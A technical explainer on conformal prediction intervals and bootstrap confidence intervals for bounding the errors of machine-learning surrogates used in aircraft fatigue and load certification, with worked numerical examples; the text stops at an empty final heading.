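# Conformal-style prediction intervals for machine-learning surrogates in safety-critical certification

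## What does it mean to bound the error of a machine-learning surrogate?

A surrogate is a learned model that approximates the output of a slower simulation, calculation or physical test. Engineers train it on cases the slow method has already worked through, and it then predicts new cases almost instantly. Bounding its error means attaching a range to each prediction and stating how often that range should contain the true value. For example, a bound might state that the true value lies within 13.5% of the prediction 95% of the time. In this field, "true value" usually means the result the slow method would have returned, so the bound covers the gap between the surrogate and that result, but not any gap between that result and the real object.

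Surrogates are used across much of science and engineering, including weather forecasting, medicine and particle physics (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*). One of that paper's examples is the air pressure at a given point on an aircraft's skin. Simulating it means solving the equations of fluid flow around the whole shape, which is slow. A surrogate predicts the pressure directly from the shape, the flow conditions and the position of the point. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) came out of an internal Airbus working group on how to verify and validate surrogates for loads and stresses. The motive for using surrogates there is that wind-tunnel tests and large simulations are slow and expensive.

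### Fatigue life, the slow way and the fast way

Metal can crack under a load too small to break it in a single pull if the load is repeated often enough. This is called fatigue, and aircraft wings are prone to it because they flex on every flight. Here, a part's fatigue life is the number of flights before a detectable crack starts.

Calculating that number takes a long series of steps. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez et al., 2025) sets them out for 38 locations on the wing of a tactical aircraft. Analysts first divide a mission into segments (taxi, climb, cruise, descent, approach) and describe each one with 12 numbers, such as airspeed, altitude and fuel weight. Fluid-dynamics simulations supply the air loads in each segment. A finite-element model, which represents the structure as many small connected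 pieces, converts the loads into stresses at each location.

Analysts then count the load cycles. Each flight has one large cycle, as the wing goes from the ground into the air and back, and many smaller ones from gusts and manoeuvres, which analysts estimate partly from the flight records of a similar aircraft. Laboratory curves for the metal give the number of cycles it survives at each stress level, so each cycle uses up a known fraction of the part's life. Miner's rule, a deliberately simple method, adds these fractions and predicts failure when their sum reaches one. If 1,000 flights of some mission use up 0.05 of the part's life, the part is predicted to last 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 such flights.

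The simulations are among the most computationally demanding steps, because analysts have to repeat them for every segment of every mission. Ladrón and colleagues fitted simple formulas and small neural networks to the recorded outputs of the chain, and kept Miner's rule for the last step. Their surrogate predicts the fatigue life of each wing location from a mission's flight parameters, without a new simulation. They present it as a complement to the traditional method, useful in early design, mission planning and maintenance.

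A surrogate's prediction of 20,000 flights is not much use by itself. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues make the same point with a product that a surrogate predicts will last 1,000 hours. The intervals 1,000 ± 1 and 1,000 ± 500 give very different information, but the figure 1,000 alone does not distinguish them.

It is even less useful to a regulator. Certification here means producing evidence that an authority accepts for using the tool in safety decisions. Lacasa and colleagues attribute the slow uptake of machine learning in aviation largely to this hurdle, since a neural network looks like a black box and its safety is hard to demonstrate. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in the sector. Ladrón and colleagues use "certifiable" to describe the aim of their pipeline, which is to give a fatigue surrogate the kind of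 statistical evidence that an authority could examine.

### Why an average error is not enough

The obvious evidence of a surrogate's accuracy is the average size of its error on cases with known answers.

A surrogate's mean absolute error doesn't show how large its worst error is or whether that prediction was too high or too low. Suppose that on ten wing locations the errors, as percentages of the true life, are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 35. The mean is 5%, but nine of the errors are 3% or less and the other is seven times the mean. If the true life in the bad case is 10,000 flights and the surrogate predicted 13,500, an inspection planned around the prediction with no safety margin could leave a cracked part in service for 3,500 flights. A prediction of 6,500 would be wrong by the same amount, but it would bring the inspection forward and cost some money.

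Lacasa and colleagues trained a neural network to predict reserve factors for fuselage panels on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 means an extreme risk of structural failure. For one type of failure, they compared predicted and true scores on roughly a million test cases and found an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Most errors were within about 0.01 of zero. But very large errors, though rare, were far more common than a bell curve fitted to the same errors would predict, and in some of these cases the network dangerously underestimated the risk of failure.

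The paper gives two reasons to expect such unevenness even when the average error is low. With dozens of input variables, some combinations will have few training examples nearby, so the model has little to interpolate from. In other regions the physics changes sharply, and a smooth approximation misses the change.

### Errors and percentiles

Two measures of error are common. The absolute error, |ŷ − y|, is the distance between the predicted value ŷ and the true value y. The relative error, |ŷ − y| / y, divides that distance by the true value and is usually quoted as a percentage. An error of 500 flights hardly matters for a part that lasts 100,000 flights (0.5%) but matters a great deal for one that lasts 1,000 (50%), so fatigue engineers favour the relative error. Both measures drop the sign, so a bound on either treats an overestimate of life the same as an underestimate, even though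 only the overestimate is dangerous.

Statisticians use percentiles to describe the largest errors in a list. The 95th percentile is the value that 95% of the errors do not exceed. The simplest way to find a percentile, which Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues use, is to sort the errors from smallest to largest, multiply the number of errors by the wanted share, round up, and take the error at that position. Their example is the list 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 9, 12, 15. It has 11 entries, and 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the 90th percentile is the tenth entry, 12.

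The same procedure applied to the ten invented wing errors gives a 90th percentile of 3% and a 95th percentile of 35%. Raising the share of cases the bound must cover by five percentage points therefore makes the bound more than eleven times larger. With ten cases, the 95th percentile is the worst error on the list, and a different draw of wing locations could have changed it completely. A percentile is much more informative than a mean, but it needs a decent number of cases to be reliable.

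### Four sets of data and their jobs

A flexible model can fit chance features of its training data as well as the underlying pattern, so its errors on that data are usually smaller than its errors on new cases. A bound based on the training errors would be too tight, so practitioners divide the cases with known answers into separate sets, one for training the model and another for calculating the bound.

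Engineers fit the model's parameters to the training set. They use the validation set to choose settings that training does not fix, such as the size of the network or when to stop training. They keep the calibration set out of both steps and use it only to measure the errors from which they compute the bound. Finally, they check how often the bound holds on the test set, which they did not use to build the model or the bound.

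The names for these data sets vary more than their roles do. Lacasa and colleagues call their sets training, calibration and validation, but they use the validation set for what most people would call testing. In the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the European Union's AI Act uses training data for fitting parameters, validation data for tuning, and testing data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. It doesn't define calibration data, so the developer has to decide where that data should come from.

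For each wing location, Ladrón and colleagues randomly assigned five of the aircraft's seven missions to training, one to validation and one to testing. They then reused the validation set for calibration, which saves data that is expensive to produce. But they had already tuned the networks by hand on those cases, so the errors there may be somewhat smaller than on new ones.

Splitting the data by mission was a careful choice, though. The dataset covers 1,064 combinations of 38 locations, seven missions and four levels of local stress concentration (how much a hole or notch magnifies the stress). A random split could have put nearly identical cases in both the training and test sets, with the same mission and location and only the stress concentration changed. Testing on such cases overstates the model's accuracy.

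### Coverage, and two kinds of interval

The target coverage, which many papers call nominal coverage, is the share of new cases that the designer wants the intervals to contain, typically 90%, 95% or 99%. The observed coverage is the share of test cases that actually fell inside their intervals. If the target was 95% and 93 of 100 test cases fell inside, the observed coverage is 93%. The shortfall could be due to chance in sampling the test cases or to a bad bound, and working out which requires a different kind of interval from the one around each prediction.

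Luko and Brown (2024), writing for the standards body ASTM International, give the textbook distinction. A prediction interval is a range for one or more future observations, while a confidence interval is a range for an unknown but fixed quantity, such as a mean or a proportion. The fatigue study contains one of each, and they are easy to confuse because both are stated at 95%.

The prediction interval for an individual part is ±13.5% of its predicted life. For a new part with a predicted life of 20,000 flights, it runs from 17,300 to 22,700 flights. About 95% of such intervals are meant to contain the true life of the part they were computed for.

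Ladrón and colleagues observed coverage of 95.24% on a test set with a limited number of cases. From this result they estimate, with 95% confidence, that the realised coverage lies between 88.25% and 98.69%. The realised coverage is the fixed but unknown share of all possible new cases that the bound would cover. The 95% confidence level describes the method for computing the interval, not the share of parts covered. If the whole exercise were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the realised coverage.

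Thousands of extra test cases would narrow the 88.25–98.69% range towards a point, because that range estimates a single number. They would not narrow the ±13.5% range in the same way, because the surrogate's errors differ from part to part, and only a better surrogate can reduce that spread. Everyday use of the word "confidence" blurs this distinction. Ladrón and colleagues write that the true life lies in the ±13.5% range with "approximately 95% confidence", but they mean coverage.

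### Reliable and narrow

High coverage is easy to get if intervals can be arbitrarily wide. Predicting that every wing part will last between zero and a billion flights would always be right, but it wouldn't help anyone decide anything. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues give 0.7 ± 100 as an example of a useless interval. They ask for intervals that are both reliable, with a statistical guarantee on how often they contain the truth, and informative, meaning narrow enough to act on. Intervals can also be too narrow and miss a large share of cases.

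There is a trade-off between the two properties. In the invented list of ten errors, a bound at the 90th percentile turns a prediction of 20,000 flights into a range of 19,400 to 20,600, while a bound at the 95th percentile gives 13,000 to 27,000. The second bound is safer but may be too wide for planning maintenance. Choosing between them is an engineering decision that depends on the consequences of a miss.

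Coverage can mislead even when it exactly matches the target. For example, a rule could choose 95 of every 100 predictions at random, give each a range that includes every number, and give the other five an empty range. It would have exactly 95% coverage but provide no information about any part.

A procedure that sets its bound from measured errors will give a poor surrogate wide intervals and a good one narrow intervals, and both can reach 95% coverage. The coverage figure is therefore evidence about the bound but little evidence about the quality of the surrogate. An engineer choosing between two surrogates should compare their interval widths at the same target coverage.

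## How do errors on a calibration set become an interval around a new prediction?

Split conformal prediction is the standard way to turn a list of measured errors into an interval with a stated coverage. It works with any surrogate, however accurate, and doesn't assume that the errors follow any particular distribution, such as a bell curve.

Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published an early form of conformal prediction in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and their students developed it over the following years (historical notes in Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). The full version requires retraining the model for every value the unknown answer might take, which is infeasible for a large neural network. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002. It requires training only one model, but the analyst must set aside some cases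 for calibration instead of using them for training.

### The procedure

The engineer starts with a finished surrogate, n calibration cases with known answers, and a target coverage of 1 − α. For a 95% target, α is 0.05.

1. Choose a score, meaning a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The simplest choice is the absolute error, |ŷ − y|.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases.
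3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up to a whole number", and take the k-th smallest score as the bound, q̂.
5. For a new case, collect every value of y whose score would be q̂ or less. With the absolute error, these values form the interval from ŷ − q̂ to ŷ + q̂.

Suppose 39 wing locations not used in training or tuning gave these invented relative errors, in per cent and sorted: 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 2.7, 2.9, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.3, 4.5, 4.8, 5.1, 5.4, 5.7, 6.0, 6.4, 6.8, 7.2, 7.6, 8.0, 8.4, 8.9, 9.4, 10.0, 16.2.

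For 95% coverage, k = 40 × 0.95 = 38. The 38th smallest error is the second largest, 10.0%, so the relative-error bound ε is 0.10. Other targets pick out other entries in the same list:

| Target coverage | k | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 8.9% |
| 95% | 38 | 10.0% |
| 97.5% | 39 | 16.2% |
| 99% | 40 | none (there is no 40th error) |

The largest error has no influence on the 95% bound. If it had been 160% instead of 16.2%, ε would still be 0.10. The procedure limits how often errors exceed the bound, but not how large those errors are.

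### Why the coverage is at least 95%

Suppose the engineer later learns the true life of the new part and adds its error to the list, making 40 errors, no two of them equal. If the new part came from the same source as the calibration parts, nothing distinguishes it from them, so its error has a probability of 1/40 of taking each place in the order from smallest to largest.

The new error is within the bound exactly when it ranks among the lowest 38 of the 40 errors. If it ranks 38th, it falls between the 37th and 38th calibration errors, which is still inside. The probability is therefore 38/40, or 95%.

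The same argument works for any n and k:

P(new score ≤ k-th smallest calibration score) = k / (n + 1)

Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, it is at least (n + 1)(1 − α) and less than (n + 1)(1 − α) + 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives the guarantee:

1 − α ≤ marginal coverage < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 39 calibration cases, marginal coverage exceeds the target by at most 2.5 percentage points, and with 999 cases by at most 0.1.

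Ties affect only the upper limit on coverage. A new score that equals the bound counts as covered, so ties can raise the coverage but can't push it below the target. If a surrogate were exactly right on every case, all the scores and the bound would be zero, and the coverage would be 100%. Ties are rare when the errors are continuous quantities. Where they occur, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest breaking them by adding a vanishingly small random number to each score.

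The proof depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. This is a weaker condition than independence. Parts drawn at random without replacement from a fixed fleet are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what remains. New parts that differ systematically from the calibration parts break the assumption.

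The engineer also has to finish the surrogate before looking at the calibration errors. In an exercise from Angelopoulos and colleagues, an analyst compares two models on the calibration set, keeps the one with the smaller average squared error and then calibrates it on the same cases. The 95% guarantee no longer holds, because the chosen model's error may be low on those cases partly by chance, which won't carry over to a new case. Ladrón and colleagues tuned their networks on their calibration cases, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their bound either.

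The 95% guarantee is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. The bound from any one calibration set may have actual coverage above or below 95%, and this coverage varies more between calibration sets when n is small.

### Why the plain 95th percentile falls short

With 20 calibration cases and a 95% target, k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ selects the 20th smallest error, which gives a marginal coverage of 20/21, or 95.2%. Simply taking the 95th percentile of the calibration errors, k = ⌈n(1 − α)⌉, selects the 19th smallest and gives a coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%.

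The 20 calibration errors divide the number line into 21 gaps, and the new error is equally likely to land in any of them. It will therefore be larger than all 20 one time in 21, a possibility the plain percentile ignores.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues calculate that when n(1 − α) is a whole number, the marginal coverage of the plain percentile is below the target by (1 − α)/(n + 1). For other values of n, rounding up recovers some or all of this loss. With 39 cases and a 95% target, both rules select the 38th error. With 40 cases, the plain percentile still selects the 38th and its coverage drops to 38/41, or 92.7%, while the corrected rule selects the 39th. With 1,000 cases, the plain percentile gives 94.9%, and the difference hardly matters.

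The correction can matter a great deal in small samples. In the earlier list of ten invented wing errors, the plain 90th percentile was the ninth error, 3%. If there are no ties, a bound set at the ninth-smallest of ten errors covers a new part with probability 9/11, or 82%. The corrected rule for 90% coverage uses the tenth error, 35%.

Software can reintroduce the problem, because many percentile functions interpolate between neighbouring values by default and can return a number slightly below the k-th score. The code that Angelopoulos and Bates supply computes the percentile at level ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/n and takes the higher neighbour. Ladrón and colleagues instead averaged the 95th percentile over many bootstrap resamples of the calibration errors, a procedure with a different justification.

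### How many calibration cases a bound requires

A finite bound exists only if k is no larger than n, since otherwise the list has no k-th entry. This condition is equivalent to n ≥ 1/α − 1, so a 90% bound requires at least 9 calibration cases, a 95% bound 19, a 99% bound 99, and a 99.9% bound 999.

With fewer cases than that, the method returns an infinite bound. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (Dubey, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) states this rule explicitly for surrogates of particle-physics calculations. The resulting interval has adequate coverage because it contains every possible value, but it is useless for the same reason. If an engineer used the largest available error instead, ten cases would give a bound with a marginal coverage of 10/11, or 91%, whatever coverage was claimed for it.

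Engineers can easily fall short of these minimums when they want separate bounds for separate parts of a structure. Ladrón and colleagues have only four calibration cases per wing location, which support a coverage target of at most 80%. Pooling all 38 locations gives 152 cases, enough for a 95% or 99% bound, but the target then applies to the locations as a group rather than to each one.

Having the minimum number of calibration cases also doesn't guarantee a stable bound. With exactly 19 cases, the 95% bound is the largest error, which can vary widely between calibration sets.

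### From a relative-error bound to a range

The last step of the procedure is trivial for the absolute error but takes some algebra for the relative error, |ŷ − y| / y, because the unknown true value y appears twice.

Take y to be positive, as a fatigue life is, and suppose the relative error is at most ε, so that |ŷ − y| ≤ εy. If the surrogate predicted too high, then ŷ − y ≤ εy, so ŷ ≤ (1 + ε)y and y is at least ŷ/(1 + ε). If it predicted too low, then y − ŷ ≤ εy, so (1 − ε)y ≤ ŷ and y is at most ŷ/(1 − ε), provided ε is below 1. Together:

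ŷ/(1 + ε) ≤ y ≤ ŷ/(1 − ε)

It is tempting to write ŷ(1 − ε) to ŷ(1 + ε) instead, since a "10% error" sounds like plus or minus 10% of the prediction. But the 10% is a share of the true value. For a predicted life of 20,000 flights, the two formulas give:

| ε | ŷ/(1 + ε) to ŷ/(1 − ε) | ŷ(1 − ε) to ŷ(1 + ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18,182 to 22,222 | 18,000 to 22,000 |
| 0.50 | 13,333 to 40,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |
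| 0.90 | 10,526 to 200,000 | 2,000 to 38,000 |
| 1.00 | 10,000 upwards, no limit | 0 to 40,000 |

Each end of the plus-or-minus range is too low by a fraction ε² of the correct limit, which is 1% when ε is 0.10 and 25% when ε is 0.50. The correct upper limit grows without bound as ε approaches 1, and there is no upper limit when ε is 1 or more. A surrogate that predicts zero for every part has a relative error of exactly 100%, so a bound of 100% can't rule out any true value above the prediction. The lower limit stays positive however large ε becomes.

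Ladrón and colleagues made this slip. They define relative error as a share of the true value but apply their 13.5% bound as a share of the prediction. For a prediction of 20,000 flights, the range should run from 17,621 to 23,121, not from 17,300 to 22,700. Their observed coverage refers to relative errors, so it applies to the corrected range. A part that lasts 23,000 flights has a relative error of 13.0% and counts as covered, but it falls outside their printed range.

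The mistake does little practical harm here, because the difference is under 2% and the printed lower limit, which is the one that matters for safety, is more cautious than the correct one. The same mistake would be worse in a surrogate for stress, where the danger is that the true stress exceeds the prediction, because the printed upper limit would be too low.

The plus-or-minus formula would have been right for fatigue damage. Since life is the number of flights divided by the damage they cause, the error in life as a fraction of the true life equals the error in damage as a fraction of the predicted damage. A life between ŷ/(1 + ε) and ŷ/(1 − ε) therefore corresponds exactly to a damage within a fraction ε of the predicted damage.

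### Dividing by the prediction, or taking logarithms

An engineer who wants a plus-or-minus range can keep the conformal guarantee by changing the score to |ŷ − y| / ŷ, which divides by the prediction instead of the true value. The interval is then ŷ(1 − ε) to ŷ(1 + ε). The engineer has to recompute and re-sort the calibration errors, because the new score can change their order. A 10% error against the true value becomes 9.1% against the prediction for an overprediction and 11.1% for an underprediction.

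The choice of denominator in the relative error determines which limit of the interval becomes uninformative when the surrogate is poor. If the error is divided by the true value, the interval has no upper limit at ε = 1. Dividing by the prediction instead brings the lower limit to zero at ε = 1, so the interval no longer excludes immediate failure. The true value is therefore the better denominator for fatigue life.

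Neither version treats overprediction and underprediction alike. If the true life is 10,000 and the prediction is 20,000, the error relative to the true value is 100%, but if the two numbers are swapped it is 50%. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists this as a drawback of percentage errors, and adds that a forecast of zero everywhere can beat a serious forecast whose errors exceed 100%. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy* (Tofallis, 2015) shows that, because of the same asymmetry, choosing the method with the lowest mean percentage error systematically favours methods that predict too low. That bias is fairly harmless for a surrogate that predicts life, but dangerous for one that predicts stress or damage.

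Tofallis proposes replacing relative error with the logarithm of the ratio of prediction to true value. Used as a conformal score, its absolute value, |ln(ŷ/y)|, gives an interval from ŷe^(−q̂) to ŷe^(q̂), which covers all values within a factor of e^(q̂) of the prediction in either direction. If the factor is 1.1, a prediction of 20,000 flights gives an interval of 18,182 to 22,000. Exchanging the prediction and the true value leaves the score unchanged, and both limits stay positive and finite for any finite bound. A factor of 5 still gives an interval of 4,000 to 100,000 flights, whereas a relative-error bound above 100% gives no upper limit.

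### True values near zero

Any score that divides by the true value becomes unstable when that value is close to zero. If a surrogate overpredicts fatigue damage by 0.002, the relative error is 0.4% when the true damage is 0.5, but 200% when it is 0.001. When the true value is exactly zero, the score is undefined. Relative errors are also a poor fit for quantities that change sign, such as the pressure coefficient on an aircraft's skin, which compares the local air pressure with that of the undisturbed air.

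The damage predictions of Ladrón and colleagues show this pattern. For damage from gusts and manoeuvres, the median relative error on the test set was 4.9% and the largest was 202%. The outliers were mainly parts with very little damage. Parts with little damage have long lives, so the life predictions also had outliers, and the largest relative error was 425%. Predicted and true lives are both positive, so a relative error above 100% must be an overprediction, and here the surrogate predicted more than five times the part's true life. Among parts with lives between 1,000 and one million flights, the largest error was 17.7%.

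The conformal guarantee still holds, because it applies to any score. But a few cases with true values near zero can set the bound for all the others. If one calibration part in ten had almost no damage and a relative error above 100%, the 95% bound on the relative error in damage would also exceed 100%. Even heavily damaged parts, which the surrogate predicts well, would then have intervals with no upper limit.

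Ladrón and colleagues avoided this by computing their bound only from parts with lives between 1,000 and one million flights. They argue, reasonably, that very long lives pose no safety problem. But nobody knows the true life of a new part, so nobody can check whether it falls in the range the bound was built for. Selecting calibration parts by their *predicted* life would solve this, because the engineer can apply the same test to a new part.

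### When only one direction is dangerous

For fatigue life, where only overprediction is dangerous, the engineer can drop the upper limit and use the whole 5% error allowance for the lower one.

To get a lower bound on life, the engineer keeps the sign of the error. The score becomes (ŷ − y) / y, which is positive for overpredictions and negative for underpredictions, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. If the k-th smallest score is ε, the lower bound on the true life is ŷ/(1 + ε), with marginal coverage of at least 95%.

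Suppose the 16.2% and 8.9% errors in the list of 39 were overpredictions, and the 10.0% and 9.4% errors were underpredictions. The underpredictions move to the bottom of the sorted list, so the 38th smallest score becomes 8.9%, and the lower limit for a prediction of 20,000 flights rises from 18,182 to 18,365. The gain is modest in this example, but a one-sided limit is never worse than the lower end of the matching two-sided interval, because removing the absolute value cannot raise a score.

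For a one-sided bound, it also makes no difference whether the error is divided by the true value or by the prediction. The conformal procedure uses only the order of the scores, so, as *A tutorial on conformal prediction (2007)* explains, any transformation that preserves the order leaves the interval unchanged. The signed error relative to the true value, the signed error relative to the prediction and the logarithm of ŷ/y all increase with ŷ/y, so they rank the calibration parts identically and give the same lower limit. The three scores differ only if the engineer takes absolute values, because each then weighs overpredictions against underpredictions differently.

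Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems*, use a one-sided bound to decide when to override a controller. They train a network to estimate the safety margin of a system in a given state, where a margin of zero or less means the system is headed for failure. Only an overestimate is dangerous, so their score is the estimated margin minus the actual one, with negative results set to zero. They subtract the conformal bound from each new estimate, and if the result for the next state is zero or less, a backup controller takes over.

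If a network underestimates the margin nearly every time, setting negative scores to zero makes the k-th score zero, so the lower limit equals the estimate. Signed scores would make the k-th score negative and move the limit above the estimate, correcting for the underestimation. Tabbara and colleagues' zeroed scores are more cautious, but in this case they give coverage above the target.

When high values are dangerous, as with stress, the score is the true value minus the prediction, and the result is an upper limit. Dubey and colleagues give this form for their particle-physics surrogates.

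Some uses require a separate guarantee for each of the two limits. An ordinary two-sided interval with 95% coverage doesn't provide this, because all of its misses could be overpredictions. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe computing a separate 97.5% bound for each side, so that the true value falls below the interval at most 2.5% of the time, and above it at most 2.5%. This raises the minimum number of calibration cases from 19 to 39.

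### Scores scaled by the model's own uncertainty

All of these intervals have a fixed width, either in absolute terms or as a proportion of the prediction. Some surrogates also output an estimate σ̂ of how uncertain each prediction is, which the score |ŷ − y| / σ̂ uses. The interval is then ŷ ± q̂σ̂. If q̂ is 2.1 and two parts each have a predicted life of 20,000 flights, the part with a σ̂ of 500 gets a range of ±1,050 flights, and the part with a σ̂ of 2,000 gets ±4,200. Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed this score in the same 2002 paper as the split method. The uncertainty estimate doesn't have to be correct for the guarantee to hold. If every σ̂ is half as large as it should be, the calibration scores and q̂ both double, and the intervals stay the same. If σ̂ is wrong by different proportions for different parts, marginal coverage still reaches the target, but the intervals are too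 wide for some parts and too narrow for others.

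## What does a bootstrap confidence interval on an error percentile tell us?

Ladrón and colleagues obtained the 13.5% bound in the fatigue study by bootstrapping, and it is not one of the calibration errors. The statistician Bradley Efron proposed bootstrapping in 1979 as a way to estimate how much a result would vary if someone collected the data again.

Collecting a second calibration set would mean running the slow simulations again, so the bootstrap draws new sets from the old one instead. An analyst who has n calibration errors:

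1. draws n errors at random from the list, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some errors appear several times and others not at all;
2. computes the 95th percentile of this resample;
3. repeats both steps thousands of times;
4. sorts the resulting percentiles and records their mean and the values 2.5% and 97.5% of the way up the list.

The last two values are the ends of a 95% bootstrap confidence interval for the percentile. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use, so that two people analysing the same data get nearly the same answer. More resamples reduce this random variation but add no information about the surrogate.

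Take the 39 invented errors from the conformal example, whose 95th percentile is the 38th smallest, 10.0%. If a resample contains the largest error, 16.2%, at least twice, that error fills both of the top two places, and the resampled percentile is 16.2%. This happens in 26% of resamples. The binomial distribution gives the other shares too, so there is no need to simulate them:

| Resampled 95th percentile | Share of resamples |
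|---|---|
| 16.2% | 26% |
| 10.0% | 34% |
| 9.4% | 21% |
| 8.9% | 11% |
| 8.4% | 5% |
| 8.0% or less | 3% |

The bootstrap mean is 11.2%, and the interval runs from 8.0% to 16.2%. The mean exceeds the conformal bound of 10.0% because the percentile equals the one outlier in a quarter of the resamples. If the outlier had been 160%, the conformal bound would be unchanged, but the bootstrap mean would be about 49%.

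### How the aircraft studies turn percentiles into limits

Lacasa and colleagues bootstrap signed errors (the true reserve factor minus the predicted one). In their illustration, the 95th percentile of the errors is 0.0448, with a bootstrap interval from 0.0379 to 0.0586. They take the midpoint, 0.048, as a more accurate estimate. They adjust the 5th percentile from −0.0432 to −0.045 in the same way. A new prediction ŷ then gets the range ŷ − 0.045 to ŷ + 0.048, which should contain the true value at least 90% of the time.

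The interval is surprisingly wide for a project with a test set of about a million cases. With a million errors, it would run only from the 94.96th to the 95.04th percentile of the list, so the illustration probably uses a much smaller sample.

Their full method for a 95% target, the global uncertainty model, applies the same two limits to every prediction. It bootstraps the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the calibration errors and sets each limit at the mean of the resampled values. A more cautious variant uses the outer ends of the two bootstrap intervals instead. In the illustration above, this variant would give ŷ − 0.0548 to ŷ + 0.0586, which is 22% wider than the interval from the full method. They then check the coverage on held-out cases.

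Ladrón and colleagues use the same approach but take the absolute error, so they need only one limit, the bootstrap mean of its 95th percentile.

### Is the midpoint a better estimate?

Hesterberg warns against using the bootstrap to improve an estimate. Resampled percentiles centre on the sample percentile, not the true one, so adding resamples cannot bring the estimate closer to the truth. If the sample percentile tends to be too low, the resampled ones tend to be lower still, and their average has roughly double the bias. He allows exceptions such as random forests, where averaging over resamples smooths a crude method. A sample percentile is also fairly crude, since it depends on only one or two errors, so his warning is worth testing for percentiles.

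For 100 distinct errors and enough resamples, the bootstrap interval always runs from the 89th to the 98th smallest error, whatever their sizes. This makes it possible to calculate how far its midpoint typically falls from the true 95th percentile (the root-mean-square distance), and to compare that with simply taking the 95th smallest error:

| Distribution of the errors | True 95th percentile | Typical miss, 95th smallest | Typical miss, midpoint |
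|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 3.00 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Heavy-tailed (share above x is 1/x²) | 4.47 | 0.97 | 1.34 |

The midpoint is slightly better in the exponential case and clearly worse in the other two. Lacasa and colleagues found more extreme errors than a distribution with exponential tails would produce, so the last row is probably closest to their case. In that row, the midpoint is too high on average, which makes the range more cautious but not more accurate.

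They also write that the resampled values converge to a Gaussian, or bell curve, but that happens only when the calibration set itself is large. Taking more resamples just brings the values closer to a fixed set of shares like those in the table of 39 errors, which has nothing between 10.0% and 16.2%. In their example, the upper end of the interval is twice as far from 0.0448 as the lower end, so the shape was lopsided. The mistake doesn't matter here, because reading off the 2.5% and 97.5% points doesn't require a bell curve.

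### What the 95% refers to

In a 95% bootstrap interval for the 95th percentile of error, the percentile refers to a share of cases, and the interval's 95% is the confidence with which it locates that percentile. The two numbers are chosen separately, so an analyst could also compute an 80% interval for the 95th percentile.

The interval is therefore not a range for the errors of new parts. Only six of the 39 invented errors lie between 8.0% and 16.2%. Choosing a bound from inside the interval also does not ensure 95% coverage. The lower end is the 34th smallest error, so by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, a bound there has a marginal coverage of 34/40, or 85%. A bound at the upper end has a marginal coverage of 39/40, or 97.5%.

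### The largest observed error is a ceiling

A bootstrap resample contains only errors from the calibration set, so no resampled percentile can exceed the largest of them. With few calibration cases, this makes high percentiles unreliable.

In the earlier list of ten wing errors, the 95th percentile is the largest error, 35%, and the next largest is 3%. About 65% of resamples contain the 35% error and the rest have a maximum of 3% or less, so the bootstrap mean is 23.7%. One of the ten parts already exceeds that bound. Even the upper end of the interval, 35%, has marginal coverage of only 91%. An engineer can at least see from the infinite conformal bound that there is too little data, but not from the bootstrap's ordinary-looking number.

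The bootstrap's failure at the maximum doesn't go away with more data. A resample includes the largest observed value with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which tends to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as n grows. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) uses this fact to prove that the bootstrap is inconsistent for the maximum of values distributed uniformly between zero and an unknown limit. For large n, the gap between the sample maximum and the limit, multiplied by n, follows an exponential distribution, which is continuous. The bootstrap version, the gap between the resample maximum and the sample maximum, is exactly zero in at least 63% of resamples.

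A known remedy is to draw fewer than n values each time. If an analyst draws 10 of 100 errors, the largest appears in only about 10% of resamples. *moonboot* (2024) describes software for this method and includes the maximum of uniformly distributed values among its test cases. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) credits Swanepoel (1986) with conditions under which the method works for a maximum. The analyst must also know or estimate how quickly the gap between the sample maximum and the true maximum shrinks as n grows. For a surrogate's worst errors, that rate depends on the shape of the tail, which a small sample can't reveal.

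A fixed percentile below the maximum is a milder case, because the number of errors above it grows with n. With n = 39, one error lies above the sample's 95th percentile; with n = 100, five do, and with n = 1,000, 50 do. Ladrón and colleagues had 152 calibration cases before they excluded very short and very long lives, so at most seven errors lay above their 95th percentile.

### An exact interval from ranks

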